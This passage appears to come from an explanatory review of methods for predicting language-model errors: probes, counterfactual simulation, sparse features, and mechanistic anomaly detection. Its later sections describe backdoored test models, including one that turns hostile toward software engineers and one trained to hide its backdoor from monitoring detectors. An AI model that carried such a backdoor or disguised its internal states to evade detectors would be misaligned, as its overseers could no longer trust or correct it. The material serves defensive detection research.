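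*Value probing* needs no swaps and takes less computation. A linear classifier trained on the verified set reads a check's result, true or false, from where it is stored in the model. The score for a new prompt is the probability that the classifier gives to the more likely result. A score of 0.98 indicates a clear value, while 0.55 indicates an ambiguous one.

They compared these methods with two common ones. The first is the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to the tokens it writes. The second is an ordinary probe, a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the residual stream. Unlike a value probe, whose training data contains no wrong answers, an ordinary probe can learn any sign of an error, including signs that occur only in dollar prompts.

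### Scoring the predictions

The studies in this section evaluate predictions by *AUC-ROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

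A method with a good AUC-ROC can still raise many false alarms when most answers are right. Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Llama got 91% of lira prompts right, so in 1,000 such prompts this cut-off would flag 72 wrong answers and 182 right ones.

### Results on ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested two shifts for each of five tasks. The table shows one shift per task, with the highest score from four confidence measures.

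| Task and shift | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Naming the recipient of an object, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Naming a city's country, new prompt language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
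| Multiple-choice exam, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter, rephrased request | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC-ROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Value probing was much less consistent.

On ordinary dollar prompts, the ordinary probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. On lira prompts, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Moving the probe to the location where the model holds the two checks raised its lira score only to 0.693, so the choice of location explains just part of counterfactual simulation's advantage on lira prompts.

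Confidence predicted errors less well when the model's accuracy was lower. In one version of the city task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country and then asked about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93 as predictors. When they came from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

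### Clear values that are wrong

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model has computed a clear value, which may still be wrong. If the model clearly represents ₤8.50 as above ₤9, that result will carry over into every verified prompt, and the wrong answer will get a high score. The same would happen if the model strongly associated a city with the wrong country.

This may be one reason why the gain was small on the multiple-choice exam, where the model mostly recalls facts. On the exam's ordinary questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation, 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues also knew less about how the model does this task. The questions range from international law to abstract algebra, and the only mechanism the researchers could use was the one that selects an option. They recommend confidence for recall tasks in general, although counterfactual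 simulation did better in most of their city tests.

Some values strongly affect the answer but predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues found such values in early layers, and suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is correct. The method could also flag a correct answer as an error if the model reached it by another procedure.

To use the method on addition, researchers would first have to settle how the model carries, which they still dispute for language models. They could then find the carry in four-digit sums and test carries from eight-digit sums by moving them into the four-digit ones. But a four-digit sum has no sixth column, so they would have to decide where to put a carry from that column. None of the ten shifts raised this problem. In one, the model read longer passages from Harry Potter, but it still only had to avoid identifying the book.

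### Judging computer programs

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both methods on a harder problem. They had two models write programs and give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each was correct. The models were poor judges, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%. To predict which verdicts were right, the researchers trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on each of the three.

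| Method | Qwen3-Coder-30B, same language | Qwen3-Coder-30B, new language | gpt-oss-20b, same language | gpt-oss-20b, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

In a new language, value probing was significantly better than the other kinds of method for Qwen3-Coder, but neither of Huang and colleagues' methods was significantly better for gpt-oss. Predicting errors was harder still on a new kind of program. When Campos and colleagues trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks, value probing's score for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.740 to 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

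Value probing read the model's state along six learned axes. The choice of axes mattered, since six random axes scored only 0.48 to 0.61 for Qwen3-Coder in new languages. Swapping values gave no significant benefit over reading them.

Much of the success came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem, both methods scored only about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language. They could therefore help decide which problems need a closer check, but were much less useful for identifying which of a problem's programs the model had misjudged.

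Huang and colleagues found that predictions generally improved as interchange intervention accuracy rose, until it was close to 1. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps along the axes changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time, but value probing on those axes scored only 0.52 to 0.58, so it barely predicted whether the verdict was right.

### Patterns that predict a rule without supporting it

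Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably indicate how it will behave. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a case where this doesn't hold. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones;
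- accept a string if its brackets are properly nested.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They differ on ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not nested. The researchers kept such strings out of training and used them to find out which rule each model had learned.

On familiar strings, some attention heads treated a bracket differently if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones at that point. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues then forced all the heads in each model to spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of these heads then applied the nesting rule less reliably, as we would expect if the heads carried it out, but models with another type applied it more reliably. Heads of the second type were therefore a sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, even though they interfered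 with it.

Li and colleagues compared many models to predict which rule each would follow, whereas Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were right. A side effect of learning a rule can help predict which rule a model will follow without helping predict which of its answers are right.

A few of the one-layer models accepted or rejected unfamiliar strings based only on the first bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have got about a quarter of them wrong and these models got at least 99% right. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Comparing how such a model handles different kinds of familiar string would not reveal that it uses another rule on unfamiliar ones.

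### Reading failures from sparse features

Researchers can also start from a model's errors and look for internal signs of them. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (May 2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts in which it had to name the person who receives an object. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers compared 24,576 features between the model's right and wrong answers.

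The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object was "the keys". The model got 42 of those 45 prompts wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results do not support the explanation that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. When they removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In repeated runs with different random prompts, "the keys" always caused trouble, but this feature ranked first in only one run of five.

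The feature alone predicted failure with an AUC-ROC of 0.839. By the counts above, a rule that only checks whether the prompt contains "the keys" would score 0.838. The 100 best features together scored 0.927, about the same as a probe on the model's ordinary internal state (0.929). The features made the signal easier to name but did not predict failure better than the probe.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested these predictions on more prompts of the same kind, so we don't know how well the predictions would work after a distribution shift. A predictor that relies on "the keys" would be little use on prompts about other objects. Counterfactual simulation starts from the mechanism behind correct answers, so it doesn't need examples of each kind of error in advance.

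### Whether an answer arose for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, proposes a more general approach. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting the knowledge stored in a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output that a model produced for an unusual reason, even if the output looks normal.

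In ARC's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Normally, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. On a new input, it might predict the same picture because a thief will replace the diamond with a fake. ARC plans to find an explanation of the normal predictions and then check whether it also covers the new prediction.

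Anomaly detection usually looks for unusual inputs. ARC points out that a model may process an unusual input in its normal way, and may also process an ordinary input abnormally. For instance, a problem that asks for the sum of two 100-digit numbers need not be an anomaly if the model adds them column by column as usual.

ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. Most practical detectors work without one, using statistics to compare a new input with trusted examples. ARC suggested testing detectors on models with a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, because the researcher then knows which outputs have an unusual cause.

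### Tests on models with two ways of answering

*Quirky* models are another test case. Researchers train them to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced them, along with a detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions. It measures how far a new example lies from the trusted ones:

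distance = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Here *x* is a list of measurements of the model's internal state, μ is their average over the trusted examples, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A difference from the average counts for more in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary.

A detector could do well on this test just by recognising the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names not in the trusted set. This made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the names had been helping the detectors.

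The detectors worked best on arithmetic. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, their average AUC-ROC was 0.932, and the best detector had a perfect score. For classifying text as positive or negative, the average was 0.528 and the best score was 0.741, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two characters. No detector worked well for every model and task.

The detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer as when they gave different ones. They can therefore detect a difference in processing, or in the names that go with it, even when the output is the same, so an alarm does not imply a wrong answer.

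### Changing the weights slightly

Detectors that look at internal states can fail if someone trains a model to make its backdoor states look normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this by changing the model's weights slightly, many times, and recording how its loss changes. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given output. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input *x* is

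score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of Corr(loss(*z*), loss(*x*))

The loss for *x* uses the model's own answer, so the researcher doesn't need to know the correct one. A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the model's answer.

In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUC-ROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on internal states. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method had an AUC-ROC of 1, compared with 0.910 for the best of them.

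Keenan and colleagues have only preliminary evidence on unfamiliar inputs, mostly from image models. When they gave a classifier pictures from a different data set, the new pictures grouped separately from the familiar ones. The method takes much more computation than reading internal states, and it needs examples where the researcher trusts both the mechanism and the answer.

They say the method works because a hidden backdoor has to rely on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behaviour. This may not apply to ordinary errors on unfamiliar inputs. A model that misaligns the columns of a long sum may depend on the same weights as it does for short sums, so its losses could still rise and fall together. A model that looks up the answers to short sums but correctly adds long ones in columns could trigger an alarm on every long sum.
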